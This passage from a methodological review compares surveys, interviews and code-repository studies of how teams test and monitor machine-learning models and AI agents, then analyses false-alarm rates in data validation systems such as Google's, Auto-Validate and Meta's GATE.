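About three quarters of the respondents who monitored had come across problems in a live system, compared with just under half of those who didn't. Some teams probably began to monitor after something went wrong, and others that didn't monitor may have had problems that nobody noticed.

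About 40 percent of respondents said it took at least three days to find and fix a problem. The question combined the two steps, so the answers don't show whether teams were slow to repair problems or slow to notice them, which is the only delay that better monitoring would reduce.

The results of an earlier survey seem much less encouraging. *ML-Enabled Systems Model Deployment and Monitoring* (Zimelewicz, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2024) reports on 188 complete replies from 25 countries, more of them from Brazil than from any other country, collected between January and April 2022. In the survey, 160 respondents estimated what percentage of the machine learning projects that reach production have their models monitored.

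| Estimated share of deployed projects with monitoring | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Under 20% | 33% |
| 20–40% | 21% |
| 40–60% | 19% |
| 60–80% | 8% |
| 80–100% | 19% |

If every estimate lay in the middle of its band, the average would be 42 percent, but it could be anywhere from 32 to 52 percent depending on where the estimates really lay. This supports the conclusion that most models had no monitoring, but not by a wide margin.

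The published margins of error make the results look more certain than they are. For the 33 percent in the top row, the paper gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 32.8 to 33.3 percent, while the usual formula for 160 respondents gives about 26 to 40 percent. Zimelewicz and colleagues used bootstrapping, repeatedly drawing random samples from the replies to see how much a result varies. Their interval is about as wide as the uncertainty in the average result across all 1,000 samples. Drawing more samples reduces that uncertainty, but not the uncertainty from having asked only 160 people.

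The 77 percent from 2025 is a share of people, and the 42 percent from 2022 is an average of people's estimates about projects, so the two figures don't contradict each other. Suppose a company has three engineers. Ana monitors the one model she looks after, Ben monitors one of his four, and Chloe monitors three of her 15. All three monitor at least one model, but the shares they monitor (100, 25 and 20 percent) average about 48 percent.

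- All three monitor a machine learning system, so the share of people who monitor is 100 percent.
- Their individual shares are 100, 25 and 20 percent, so the average estimate is 48 percent.
- Together they monitor five of 20 models, so the share of models with monitoring is 25 percent.

If engineer i has nᵢ models and monitors mᵢ of them, the share of people is the proportion of engineers with mᵢ > 0, the average estimate is the mean of mᵢ / nᵢ, and the share of models is Σmᵢ / Σnᵢ. The three agree if every engineer has the same number of models and monitors either all or none of them. They differ when engineers monitor only their most important models, which is sensible if time is short.

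Naveed's survey measured the share of people who run each check. Zimelewicz's came closest to measuring the average of people's estimates, although the phrase "based on your experience" leaves it unclear whether respondents should describe their own projects or the industry as a whole. Neither survey measured the share of models that get each check, which would require listing a company's models and examining each one.

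Zimelewicz and colleagues also asked people which aspects of their deployed models they monitored. Of the 153 who answered, around 63 percent chose inputs and outputs, and 13 percent chose fairness.

### Why missing ground truth looks like a minor problem

Naveed and colleagues asked the people who did monitoring to describe their difficulties with it in their own words, then sorted the answers into four themes. Operational overhead made up 40 percent of the answers, complicated set-up 31 percent, connecting the monitoring tools to the rest of the system 21 percent, and data quality and availability 8 percent. The last theme includes missing ground-truth labels, which Naveed and colleagues conclude were not a major concern.

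Only 31 people, 34 percent of the sample, answered this question. If the percentages are shares of those people, 8 percent is two or three of them, and one more complaint about labels would have raised the figure by about three points. Thirty-one answers are too few to conclude much about how common such complaints are.

The themes also overlap. The researchers counted the cost of labelling data as overhead, although teams incur it because they lack ground truth. Overhead also included false alarms and the resulting alert fatigue, learning new tools, adapting them by hand, and storing large volumes of logs. Readers therefore can't tell from the 40 percent figure whether false alarms or maintenance caused more trouble. The researchers put another complaint about "noisy alerts" under set-up, because the respondent mentioned it alongside the work of configuring drift checks.

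People without monitoring didn't answer this question. That would exclude engineers at a bank that had given up measuring its model's accuracy because borrowers take years to repay, if the bank had no other monitoring. Those who did monitor often tracked things that need no labels, such as response time. The engineers in Shankar's interviews, who were responsible for how well models predicted, named label delay as their most frequent data problem.

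Two earlier surveys, with respondents mainly from Asia, also reported contrary results. According to Serban and colleagues, Wan and colleagues and Ishikawa and Yoshioka both found that testing machine learning was particularly difficult, partly because engineers could not tell whether an output was correct. Those surveys asked about difficulties in building such systems, not monitoring them, so people may think of missing ground truth more readily when they consider tests before release.

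Zimelewicz and colleagues similarly found that about three quarters of their respondents considered deployment and monitoring important, but only around 30 percent rated monitoring as difficult. It is strange, then, that so many models are not monitored. People who have never monitored a model may not know how hard it is. When asked about problems, respondents mentioned having to build their own tools, not knowing which metrics to choose, and lacking experience.

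### How teams check AI agents

Surveys of people who build AI agents ask about different checks, since an agent's output often has no single right answer. The best-known example, *Measuring Agents in Production*, collected 306 valid responses from July to October 2025, mostly through events and courses run by the University of California, Berkeley, and through professional networks. It also includes 20 case studies based on interviews.

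In this survey, 74 percent of systems used human review, 52 percent used LLM judges and 42 percent used rule-based checks. These percentages are based on 31 responses. The survey received 306 responses, but the researchers kept only the 86 about systems in production or in a pilot, and 31 of these answered the question about evaluation. The question was in an optional second part of the questionnaire that many people skipped.

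| Method | Share | Systems (of 31) |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | 74% | 23 |
| Model-based methods, including LLM judges | 52% | 16 |
| Rule-based checks | 42% | 13 |

The counts for model-based and rule-based methods differ by three systems, which could easily be due to chance. Human review leads by more, but its figure of 74 percent has a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

Respondents ticked every method that gave them confidence in their system's output, so the answers don't show which one they relied on most. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes 74 percent of the agents as depending primarily on human evaluation. The 52 percent reported for "LLM judge" also covers several other methods, such as asking a model the same question repeatedly and comparing the answers, because the questionnaire grouped them with judges.

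Human review can also mean either testing an agent or approving its outputs. In some of the case studies, experts tested the agent during development by judging sample outputs. In others, a person approved each output before it took effect. One company's agent suggests how to repair a failing computer system, and an engineer decides whether to carry out the repair. This safeguard may catch a bad suggestion, but the company learns how often the agent is wrong only if someone keeps count.

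Of the 31 systems, 12 (about 39 percent) combined human review with model-based methods. Another four used model-based methods without human review. All the interviewed teams that used an LLM judge also had people check some of its work. In two of the case studies, the judge gave each response a confidence score. Experts then reviewed the responses with low scores, plus a random sample of those with high scores, which could reveal mistakes the judge was confident about.

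Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark and relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring instead. Four of the five that had built one assembled it from material they already had, such as logs and support tickets. Teams in regulated fields had no public data to start from, and one spent months collecting and labelling examples. Teams that adapted an agent to each client would have needed a new benchmark for each one.

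Agents that write code were again easier to check than others. To check its agent, for example, a team that automated insurance approvals had to wait for consequences such as financial losses or delays for patients. The share of teams with automatic checks in any such survey will therefore depend a good deal on how many build coding agents.

The researchers rightly present their results as qualitative evidence of how practitioners work, not as firm estimates of how common each method is. The survey received 31 answers, mostly from people in touch with one university's events and networks.

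### Testing at 27 start-ups

The survey in *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is the smallest of the recent ones and gives the clearest account of who was asked. The researchers invited 50 AI product companies connected with one start-up accelerator, and 27 replied between December 2025 and January 2026. That response rate of 54 percent, compared with under 3 percent in Microsoft's 2024 survey, makes the results a reasonable guide to those 50 companies, but not to companies outside the accelerator.

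Each company chose one of five levels to describe how it evaluated its product. The paper gives figures for four of them:

| Level | Share | Companies (of 27) |
|---|---|---|
| No explicit criteria | 25.9% | 7 |
| A few good examples, inspected by hand | 33.3% | 9 |
| Structured test sets with an automated pipeline | 11.1% | 3 |
| A/B tests that feed back into development | 22.2% | 6 |

Lu and colleagues write that only 11.1 percent of companies had structured test sets and automated pipelines. But each company could choose only one level on a scale that ran from no criteria up to A/B tests, and a company with both an automated test set and A/B tests would presumably have chosen A/B tests. The number with automated test sets is therefore between three and nine, or 11 to 33 percent, which is a minority of the companies even at the upper end.

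At 19 of the 27 companies (70.4 percent), developers did the testing as a side task. Five had dedicated testing staff, and three relied entirely on user feedback after release. Testing done as a side task isn't necessarily bad, but developers who test between other jobs have little time to update test sets and can easily postpone the work before a deadline.

The survey also asked companies how confident they were that changing the model or prompt had improved their product. Seven were highly confident, 17 had low confidence and two had none. As reported, the answer options paired high confidence with having an established evaluation system and low confidence with lacking one, so a company that had extensive tests but still doubted its results had no suitable option. The replies therefore can't show that evaluation systems make companies more confident.

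Lu and colleagues used the survey to argue for their paper's main subject, a benchmark built from tasks that seven companies supplied. This gave them a reason to emphasise how little testing the start-ups did, but the counts are clear enough for readers to draw their own conclusions.

### Which figures can be compared

The table puts the surveys side by side, with the number of answers behind each one's main figures.

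| Survey | Date | Answers | What the percentages describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serban and colleagues | Published 2020 | Up to 313 | People rating their team's practices |
| Zimelewicz and colleagues | Early 2022 | 160 | People estimating a share of projects |
| Naveed and colleagues | Published 2025 | 91 | People who do or don't monitor |
| *Measuring Agents in Production* | July–October 2025 | 31 | Deployed agents |
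| Lu and colleagues | December 2025–January 2026 | 27 | Start-ups |

The figures for monitoring rise from 42 percent in 2022 to 77 percent in 2025, but the surveys are too different to show a trend. The example of Ana, Ben and Chloe shows that a gap that large could arise within one company on the same day. The respondents also came from different countries, and the researchers recruited them in different ways. Putting the start-ups' 11.1 percent at the end of the series would make monitoring appear to decline. To measure a trend, researchers would have to repeat the same question with similar people or, better, with the same teams.

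Comparisons within one survey are much more reliable, because the same people answered every question on the same scale. Serban's respondents may have exaggerated how much they tested, but they had no obvious reason to exaggerate more about metrics than about regression tests, so the ranking of practices is more trustworthy than the percentages.

Automatically repeated tests were not common in any of three surveys, which reached very different people over about six years. They came 27th of 29 practices in Serban's survey. At Microsoft in 2024, scheduled automatic evaluation was the least used of the eleven practices in the table given earlier. Among the 27 start-ups, at most nine had an automated test set. These results need to be compared with some care because the surveys define the practice differently, and a regression test of ordinary code is not the same as a nightly evaluation of a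 language model. Because of self-selection, the real figures are probably lower still.

None of these surveys fully separates the states of use described earlier. Researchers could separate them better by also asking whether the team has ever stopped using the check and when someone last changed something because of it.

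## Team audits and code repositories compared with what people say

Researchers can go beyond questionnaires by questioning a team closely about a fixed list of checks, or by reading the tests in its code. Google's engineers took the first approach in 2017, and several research groups have since read the tests in public repositories.

### Google's interviews with 36 teams

Breck and colleagues met 36 teams from across Google and scored each one against their 28 tests. They did this in structured interviews, so the scores still depend on what people said, but the interviewers could ask follow-up questions. Breck and colleagues added up each team's points (half for a manual test, one for an automatic one) within each group of seven tests and took the lowest of the four sums as the final score:

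score = min(data, model development, infrastructure, monitoring)

Suppose the online shop's team earns 5 points for data, 4 for model development, 3.5 for infrastructure and 0.5 for monitoring. Its average is 3.25, but its score is 0.5, the lowest of the four, which Breck and colleagues interpret as a warning of possibly serious gaps. They call a system "reasonably tested" if it scores above 2 and up to 3, and they describe scores above 3 and up to 5 as strong automated testing. The scoring rule doesn't quite fit these descriptions, because a team that runs all 28 tests by hand gets 3.5 in every group and so reaches the band for strong automated testing without automating any tests.

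No test was used by more than 80 percent of the 36 teams, so each test was missing from at least eight of them. But for most of the tests, at least half of the teams earned some credit.

In their discussion, Breck and colleagues describe two tests as rare. The first is an integration test, which runs the whole pipeline from raw data to live predictions. Teams that had one often left out training, partly because they trained their models with improvised scripts and manual steps. The second checks for mismatches between training and live values, known as training-serving skew. They call it "perhaps the most important and least implemented test", because skew had caused problems in many teams' live systems.

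Canary releases were much more common, usually because a team's release software made them easy. One team without such software tried a canary release once and found it so painful that it would never do another. Convenience seems to have influenced these teams at least as much as the harm a fault could do. Breck and colleagues also scored an imaginary system built on TFX, Google's platform for machine learning pipelines. Following the platform's standard recommendations was enough for the system to score as reasonably tested. They had not yet scored any real systems built this way.

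The interviews also revealed problems that a questionnaire would probably have missed. One team discovered that a thousand-line file that created its model's inputs had no tests. A team that worked on speech confidently answered that its system could not be biased because it dealt only with sound waves. When the interviewers asked how well it worked for speakers of African American Vernacular English, the team paused and agreed that it had not considered this.

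Several teams assumed that someone else, such as the team running the larger service that supplied their data, would notice their problems. An engineer on such a team could honestly report that the data is checked, even if the supplier doesn't check what the engineer's team needs.

These results are almost ten years old and describe one company, and Breck and colleagues don't explain how they chose the teams. Some teams also decided to write or automate tests because of the interviews, so the interviews changed what they were measuring.

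### Tests in eleven public projects

Openja and colleagues read the tests themselves, in 11 projects. They had 138 suitable projects before the last selection step, which required tests in Python or C/C++. It is puzzling that this step removed so many, because these are the main languages of machine learning. It is therefore hard to know which other projects the 11 resemble.

The eleven projects include Apollo, a driverless-car platform with 28 models, and Paperless-ng, a program that files scanned documents. The researchers randomly sampled 207 of Apollo's 439 test cases and 196 of Paperless-ng's 398, and did the same for the other projects. They labelled each test by its strategy (how it looks for a fault), the property it tests and its type, such as a unit test. They found 15 main categories of strategy, 17 properties and 13 types.

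Common strategies included negative testing, in which a test supplies bad input and confirms that the program reports an error. For example, the shop could submit an order with a negative weight and check that the program rejects it. Statistical tests and tests that accept results within a set tolerance were also common.

Only three to five of the 17 properties (20 to 30 percent) were frequently tested, among them correctness, consistency and efficiency. Bias and fairness accounted for 6 percent in recommender systems and 3.9 percent in computer vision. Security and privacy accounted for 2 percent in computer vision and 0.5 percent in language processing.

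A team that devotes a small share of its tests to a property isn't necessarily neglecting it. One thorough fairness test before each release might be enough, while a team may need dozens of small tests to confirm that its code computes the right values. Some properties also matter little in some projects.

### What agent projects test

In *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025) applied a similar method to 39 frameworks of reusable code for building agents and 439 applications built with them. They found 15,964 test functions in the frameworks and 110,891 in the applications, then took a sample from each group and labelled what each sampled test examined.

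| What the test examined | Frameworks (377 tests) | Applications (382 tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and data-handling code | 112 (30%) | 149 (39%) |
| The language model | 18 (5%) | 19 (5%) |
| Prompts | about 1% | about 1% |

Most of the remaining tests examined other ordinary code, such as workflows, logging and configuration. According to the paper's abstract, over 70 percent of testing effort goes to tools and workflows alone. That figure can't be right for the frameworks, where the four most tested categories, including these two, add up to only 65 percent.

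By comparison, 24 to 30 percent of tests in traditional machine learning projects examine the model, according to Hasan and colleagues, who base the figure on the work of Openja and colleagues. Part of the difference is reasonable because traditional projects usually train their own models, while most agent developers use a model that another company trained and tested.

Agent developers also often remove the model from their tests. Between a fifth and a quarter of the tests used a test double, a stand-in for some part of the system. In one example, the test intercepts a call to OpenAI's service and returns a stored response. This makes the test fast, free and repeatable. The test checks whether the program can handle that response, but it would still pass if the real model's responses got worse.

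Few tests dealt directly with variable output. Four of the 382 application tests, and none of the framework tests, used DeepEval, a tool that can score outputs with an LLM judge. One of them used the judge to check that an agent's answer about a job application named the right company and no other, and passed if the answer scored at least 0.7.

These percentages are less certain than you would expect from the sample sizes. In a random sample of 382 tests, a share of 5 percent would have a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. But ten of the 439 applications contained about 70 percent of the test functions, and the researchers sampled each application in proportion to its number of tests, so about 267 of the 382 tests came from those ten applications. The labels were also hard to assign. When two researchers independently recorded what each test examined, their agreement, measured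 by Cohen's kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.87 only after a third researcher had settled the conflicts.

When selecting applications, the researchers excluded 705 of 1,144 active projects, or 62 percent, because they had fewer than two test files. Some of the 705 may have tests under other names, since the researchers counted only files whose names began with "test_". The table therefore describes the minority of projects that had clearly labelled tests.

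The same naming rule may explain part of the low figure for prompts. A team might keep 50 sample questions in a data file and run them with a separate evaluation script, which the researchers would not have counted. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of files, including code, documentation, configuration and evaluation files, from 157 agent projects with at least 100 GitHub stars each in May 2026.

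| What the repository contained | Projects (of 157) |
|---|---|
| Conventional software tests | 137 (87.3%) |
| Security or safety tests | 95 (60.5%) |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or simulated attacks | 78 (49.7%) |
| Tests of prompt injection or similar attacks | 8 (5.1%) |

In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or file so that an agent follows them instead of the user's. Dai and colleagues found 45 projects in which untrusted text could influence an agent's later actions, and 44 of them (97.8 percent) had no test for such attacks.

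So about half of the projects had some way to evaluate an agent's behaviour. This is compatible with the 5 percent in the earlier study because Dai and colleagues counted projects with at least one such evaluation, while Hasan and colleagues counted individual tests. Dai and colleagues did not measure how well their reviewers agreed, and they used a language model to help find relevant files, though people checked the results.

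### Whether the tests would catch a fault

A project can have many tests that still miss most faults. Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, measured this in ten popular agents. They concentrated on the code that acts on a model's output, for example by reading which tool the model chose and running it. On average, this code made up 22 percent of an agent's lines.

The researchers measured line coverage, which is the share of lines that run at least once during testing. A line can run without any test examining its result, so they also used mutation testing, in which a program makes small changes to the code, such as replacing "greater than" with "less than", and reruns the tests. If a test that used to pass now fails, it has detected the change. The table gives both measures for six of the agents.

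| Agent | Main use | Lines covered | Planted faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code | Coding | 92.8% | 70.9% |
| OpenClaw | General | 56.7% | 53.2% |
| Aider | Coding | 53.9% | 35.1% |
| PR-Agent | Code review | 27.1% | 16.9% |
| GPT Researcher | Research reports | 10.7% | 4.5% |
| RD-Agent | Research and development | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Average of all ten | | 44.3% | 33.6% |

Counting tests isn't enough to judge how well a project is tested. Aider and PR-Agent are both Python projects with about 20,000 lines of code each, and they have 489 and 478 tests, but Aider's tests caught twice as large a share of the planted faults.

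Xiong and colleagues argue that developers give too little attention to the code that handles model output. The figures show that this code is weakly tested, but they offer little evidence that it is tested less well than the rest. Its line coverage was somewhat lower than the whole project's (44 versus 49 percent), but its branch coverage, the share of possible decisions that the tests exercise, was somewhat higher (41 versus 37 percent).

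The researchers also built a program that writes tests for this code. It found 122 real bugs in the latest versions of the agents, 88 of them previously unknown, and developers had confirmed 69 by the time the paper was submitted. The agents' existing tests had evidently missed many real faults as well as planted ones. The new tests caught only 43 of 250 past bugs in these projects.

### Stated and observed practice side by side

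None of these studies compared what a team said about its checks with that team's code. The best available comparison is between surveys and interviews with some teams and code repositories from others.

| Practice | What people reported | What researchers found in repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Testing correctness | Accuracy and similar measures dominated 128 answers | Among the few frequently tested properties |
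| Testing for bias | About 6% of the same answers | 6% in recommender systems, 3.9% in computer vision |
| Evaluating agents | 5 of 20 interviewed teams had built a benchmark | 78 of 157 projects had evaluations, benchmarks or simulated attacks |
| LLM judges | 16 of 31 agents used them or similar methods | 4 of 382 application tests used DeepEval |
| Human review | 23 of 31 agents | Usually leaves no test file |

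The reported figures in the first two rows come from *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components*, and those in the other three come from *Measuring Agents in Production*. The repository figures come from Openja, Dai, Hasan and their colleagues.

Correctness is far ahead of bias in both of the first two rows, so people's accounts of what they mostly test seem broadly right. The similar percentages for bias are probably a coincidence, because one row counts answers and the other counts tests. The survey of 29 practices by Serban and colleagues ranked tests of feature code near the bottom, which fits the untested thousand-line file at Google.

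For agent evaluation, the figure observed in repositories is twice the figure people report. If people were exaggerating, the reported figure would be higher. The definitions differ. A single evaluation script is enough to count in the repository study, but it would not amount to a benchmark. The repositories also include many coding agents, which are easier to evaluate.

The two figures in the row for LLM judges could both be true of the same projects, even though about half of the agents in the survey use a judge and only 1 percent of the tests in the repositories do. The 439 applications had an average of about 253 test functions each. If half of them had five tests with an LLM judge and the other half had none, half of the projects would use a judge, but only about 1 percent of the tests would. The repository figure therefore can't show that the survey respondents exaggerated.

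### What each method misses

People may overstate their testing because they want to look careful, or because they remember writing a check and assume it still runs. They can also be sincerely wrong about what they have covered, as the speech team at Google was. Respondents may also leave out tests, such as those a colleague wrote.

Repositories are most likely to omit monitoring, canary releases and human review, which were all common in interviews or surveys. Test data may also be too private to publish. Dai and colleagues report that they could not see hosted services or deployment settings, among other things.

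Inspecting repositories can also make testing look more common than it is, so the true figure may not lie between the observed one and the reported one. The researchers chose popular projects, which probably test more than most, and in some cases excluded those without test files. Projects also copy tests along with other people's code. Hasan and colleagues found many copied framework tests in the applications and removed the exact copies, but a test with one altered line would have stayed in.

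Researchers could measure how far people overstate their testing by asking engineers at one company which checks their teams run, then inspecting the code, the monitoring system and the records of recent test runs. For each check, they could count how many teams reported it but didn't have it, and how many had it but left it out.

### Whether anyone acts on a failure

Breck and colleagues advise against tests that partly train a model and compare the result with a stored one (the "golden file"), because they are difficult to maintain "without blindly updating the golden file". A failure gives little idea of the cause, so an engineer in a hurry may save the new result as the correct one. The test then passes again, and anyone who reads the repository later will see what looks like a working check.

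Snapshot tests, which compare a program's output with a saved copy, create the same temptation. They made up 5.3 percent of the framework tests and 0.5 percent of the application tests that Hasan and colleagues examined.

Pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a project's maintainers can accept or reject, are beginning to provide evidence about how people treat tests. *An Empirical Study of Tests in Agentic Pull Requests* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026) examined pull requests submitted by AI coding agents. The share that included tests rose from 31 to 52 percent over the study period, but maintainers accepted requests with and without tests at largely similar rates.

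This might mean that maintainers don't care much whether a change comes with tests. But the requests with tests also tended to be larger, and maintainers may be more reluctant to accept large changes, which could hide a preference for tests. Haque and colleagues identified tests by file name and did not assess their quality, so some of the tests may have been too poor to make a request more appealing.

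Records of failed test runs would be more informative. Many public projects keep them, so researchers could count how often maintainers accepted a change while a test was failing, how often someone repaired the code, and how often someone edited or deleted the test instead.

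## False alarms and upkeep in validation systems that were deployed

Code repositories rarely show what happened after a check failed, but some companies that built data validation systems, which automatically run large numbers of data checks, have published part of this evidence. Their figures are easier to interpret if we know how many false alarms a team should expect.

### A 1 percent error rate on 100 columns

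Suppose the online shop's order data has 100 columns, and the team runs a drift check on each one every night. When nothing is wrong, each check has a 1 percent chance of raising a false alarm, independently of the others. The chance of at least one false alarm on a given day is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The team should expect one false alarm a day on average, or 30 in 30 days. If one real fault also occurs that month and a check catches it, about one alert in 31 matters, a precision of 3 percent. For m columns, T days, F real faults, a false-alarm rate of α and a recall of r,

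precision = rF / (rF + αmT)

Precision therefore depends on how often the data is faulty as well as on the quality of the checks.

The obvious way to reduce false alarms is to set a stricter threshold. The table is based on the assumptions that each check measures how many standard deviations a column is from its usual level and that normal variation follows a bell curve. A large fault moves the column by six standard deviations and a small one by three.

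| False-alarm rate per check | Threshold (standard deviations) | False alarms in 30 days | Large fault caught on first day | Small fault caught on first day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.6 | 30 | over 99.9% | 66% |
| 0.1% | 3.3 | 3 | 99.7% | 39% |
| 0.01% | 3.9 | 0.3 | 98% | 19% |

Lowering the false alarm rate from 1 to 0.1 percent removes 27 of the 30 false alarms and hardly affects the detection of large faults. With one large fault a month, about one alert in four would then point to a real fault. The checks would miss many more small faults on the first day. Brief ones may never be caught, but those that persist can still trigger an alert later. If the days are independent, a small fault that lasts five days has a 91 percent chance of raising an alert at the 0.1 percent setting.

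Columns in real data are seldom independent. Suppose the shop's columns form ten groups of ten, and all the checks in a group go off together. At the 1 percent setting, the team still gets 30 false alarms a month on average, because the average total is the same whether or not the checks are related. But the alarms come in about three bursts of ten, and the chance of any false alarm on a given day falls from 63 percent to about 10 percent. If the software combines each burst into one message, the team gets about three false messages a month instead of 30.

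### Draft rules that nobody corrects

Writing 100 checks by hand takes time, so some tools draft them from existing data. Google built its validation system into its TFX platform, and hundreds of product teams use it, according to Zinkevich and colleagues. Sometimes the data is fine and the schema is out of date, so when new data doesn't match the schema, the system's warnings include suggested improvements to it, as Lwakatare, Rånge and colleagues (2021) explain in *On the experiences of adopting automated data validation*.

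In *Auto-Validate*, Song and He (2021) tested draft validation rules that nobody had corrected, using data at Microsoft. Given a column of dates from March 2019, Google's tool drafted a rule that allowed only the dates it had already seen, so the first April date would have raised a false alarm. Google's uncorrected rules raised false alarms on over 90 percent of text columns from Microsoft's production data, and rules from Deequ, Amazon's tool, did so on over 20 percent.

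These figures describe early versions of the tools, used without the review of each draft that Google advised in its documentation. Song and He were also presenting a competing method. Still, their results show how much of the work is in reviewing the drafts.

Their own method describes text by its pattern, such as three letters, two digits and four digits for a date. To decide how general the pattern should be, it searches the company's other data for columns with matching values. For example, it would reject a time pattern ending in "AM" as too narrow, because many columns with matching values also contain afternoon times.

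Song and He took 1,000 columns, derived rules from the first 10 percent of the values in each, and counted any alert on the rest as false. They set aside 429 columns that had no meaningful pattern, many of which contained ordinary language. The best version of their method raised no false alarms on 96 percent of the other 571. They call this figure "precision", but it is not the share of alerts that were real.

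They also labelled the columns by hand, which gave almost the same figure. But the early and late values came from the same stored column, so the test provides little evidence about how the rules would hold up over months of changes. Microsoft released part of the technology in its Azure Purview product as a feature that tags columns by type, which is a different task from raising alerts about them.

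### Limits learned from past runs

In a later Microsoft project, *Auto-Validate by-History* (Tu, He and colleagues, 2023), the user sets an acceptable false alarm rate, for example 0.1 percent per column. The program then chooses measures, such as the number of rows or the share of missing values, and calculates limits from previous runs of the same pipeline.

For a measure whose distribution is unknown, it can use Chebyshev's inequality:

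P(|X − μ| ≥ kσ) ≤ 1/k²

Here X is the new value, μ is the mean, σ is the standard deviation and k is the threshold. To guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 0.1 percent this way, k must be about 32, compared with 3.3 if the values follow a bell curve. A limit that wide would miss most faults. The program therefore uses tighter limits where it can, such as for averages over many rows, which tend to follow a bell curve.

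When the program applies several rules to one column, it adds up their false-alarm rates and keeps the total within the user's limit. For example, rules with rates of 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 percent have a combined rate of at most 0.1 percent, even if they often go off together. At each step, the program adds the rule that catches the most additional faults relative to its false-alarm rate.

Tu and colleagues followed 2,000 columns through 60 consecutive runs. At each of 30 points, the program examined the previous 30 runs and judged the next one. The researchers counted every alert on real data as false because they assumed engineers would already have caught and fixed any bad run. They inspected a sample by hand and found no faults. But they built the program because they consider data faults silent and hard to catch. If the data they didn't inspect contained a few such faults, some of the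 alerts they counted as false may have been correct.

To measure recall, the researchers replaced real batches with similar columns from other pipelines or planted common errors in them. Their program beat more than 20 other methods on combined precision and recall. However, the main benchmark contained 40,000 tests with substituted data and 60,000 with real data, so faults were far more common than in daily use. With this mix, a check that catches 80 percent of faults and has a false-alarm rate of 1 percent would have a precision of 98 percent. If only one batch in 1,000 were faulty, its precision would be about 7 percent.

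In these tests Google's and Amazon's tools raised few false alarms but missed many faults, the opposite of what Song and He found on text columns. Tu and colleagues blame fixed settings that don't adapt to each pipeline. A tool's false-alarm rate therefore depends on its settings and the data, so a team can't look up a single rate before adopting it.

### Alerts that predict a worse model

Shreya Shankar, who led the interviews with 18 engineers, also worked on a validation system during an internship at Meta. In *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning*, Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) describe testing it on two recommender systems, each with at least 20,000 input columns. An earlier version, *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (2023), identifies the data as Instagram's. If each column had its own check with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the checks would produce at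 least 200 false alarms a day for each recommender system.

The company already had schema checks and other rules, but many faults still got through. Engineers had to list the columns and limits themselves, which became too hard to keep up as the data changed and people left. The company had also tried to build a tool whose alert thresholds engineers set by hand, but eventually abandoned it.

The new method, called GATE, works in four steps:

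1. For each day and column, it calculates six statistics, including the share of values present, the mean and the distance from the previous day's distribution.
2. It expresses each statistic as a number of standard deviations from its average over the past week.
3. It groups columns that tend to change together and averages their results.
4. It compares the day with the most similar earlier days and raises an alert if even these are very different.

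GATE's last step reduces false alarms from weekly patterns. A check that compares each day only with the day before may go off every Monday because people behave differently at weekends. GATE can compare a Monday with earlier Mondays instead.

Shankar and colleagues counted an alert as correct if the model then performed worse, meaning that its prediction error rose, its predicted probabilities no longer matched actual click rates, or the number of clicks fell. They tried three definitions of how large the change had to be, and an on-call engineer confirmed that these were sensible.

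They compared methods at the threshold where each caught 90 percent of failures. GATE's precision averaged 2.9 times that of an existing method in the first system and 1.3 times in the second. The evidence is limited because each dataset covered only a month. Under the strictest definition, the first system had about five bad days, so reaching 90 percent recall meant catching all five. A single hard-to-detect day could have changed the result considerably.

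The second system failed on 44 to 59 percent of days, depending on how failure was defined. Under the mildest definition, alerting every day would have given 59 percent precision, which left little room for a large improvement. Across all thresholds, GATE did slightly worse there than the existing method.

Shankar and colleagues report that GATE reduced alert fatigue among on-call engineers, but they give no count of alerts before and after. In one case they describe, engineers had spent several days searching for the cause of a drop in a model's performance. The model had more than 10,000 input columns, and most of them looked abnormal. The group that GATE ranked as most abnormal contained many audio columns, which pointed the engineers to a bug involving sound.

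### Who decides that an alert is false

The systems above use different definitions of a false alarm, so their results can't be ranked against each other.

| System | What makes an alert false | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Google's validation system | The data is fine and the schema needs to change | The team that reviews the alert |
| Song and He | It concerns later values from the same column | A program, checked against labels made by hand |
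| Tu and colleagues | It concerns a real batch from a live pipeline | The researchers, by assumption and a sample inspection |
| Shankar and colleagues | The model does not perform worse afterwards | Measured performance, with limits that an engineer confirmed |

Suppose one of the shop's carriers starts to write "EXPRESS" instead of "express", and a check raises an alert, but the shop's model ignores capitalization. A team using Google's system might regard the new spelling as a fault and ask the carrier to correct it, which would make the alert correct. Under Meta's definition, the alert is false because the model is unaffected. Conversely, if people click less on a public holiday because they are outdoors, the day counts as a failure under Meta's definition even though nothing is wrong with the data.

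Security teams have dealt with this problem for longer, and they distinguish false alarms from "benign triggers". *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports interviews with 21 people at seven security operations centres, where staff watch for intrusions. The interviewees used "false alarm" for an alert with no real event behind it. A benign trigger is a correct alert with a legitimate explanation, such as an outdated program that the company keeps because an old system needs it. Most of the alerts that people called false positives were benign triggers.

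The shop's December drift alert, raised when the northern warehouse sends more parcels than usual, is also a benign trigger. A more accurate statistical test would still raise this alert, perhaps sooner, because the distribution really has changed. To prevent it, the program would need to account for the Christmas season.

### How many false alarms people accept

Engineers at Meta required a minimum recall for the new system. They did not specify a minimum precision, but Shankar and colleagues understood that the engineers would stop paying attention if precision fell too low.

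Tools that search ordinary code for bugs face the same problem. *What Developers Want and Need from Program Analysis* (Christakis and Bird, 2016) combined interviews and surveys of Microsoft developers with defect records to find out what makes such tools attractive. Developers' tolerance for false warnings in ordinary software may not carry over to data checks. A developer can often judge a warning by reading a few lines of code, while someone who receives a drift alert may have to trace the data back through several systems.

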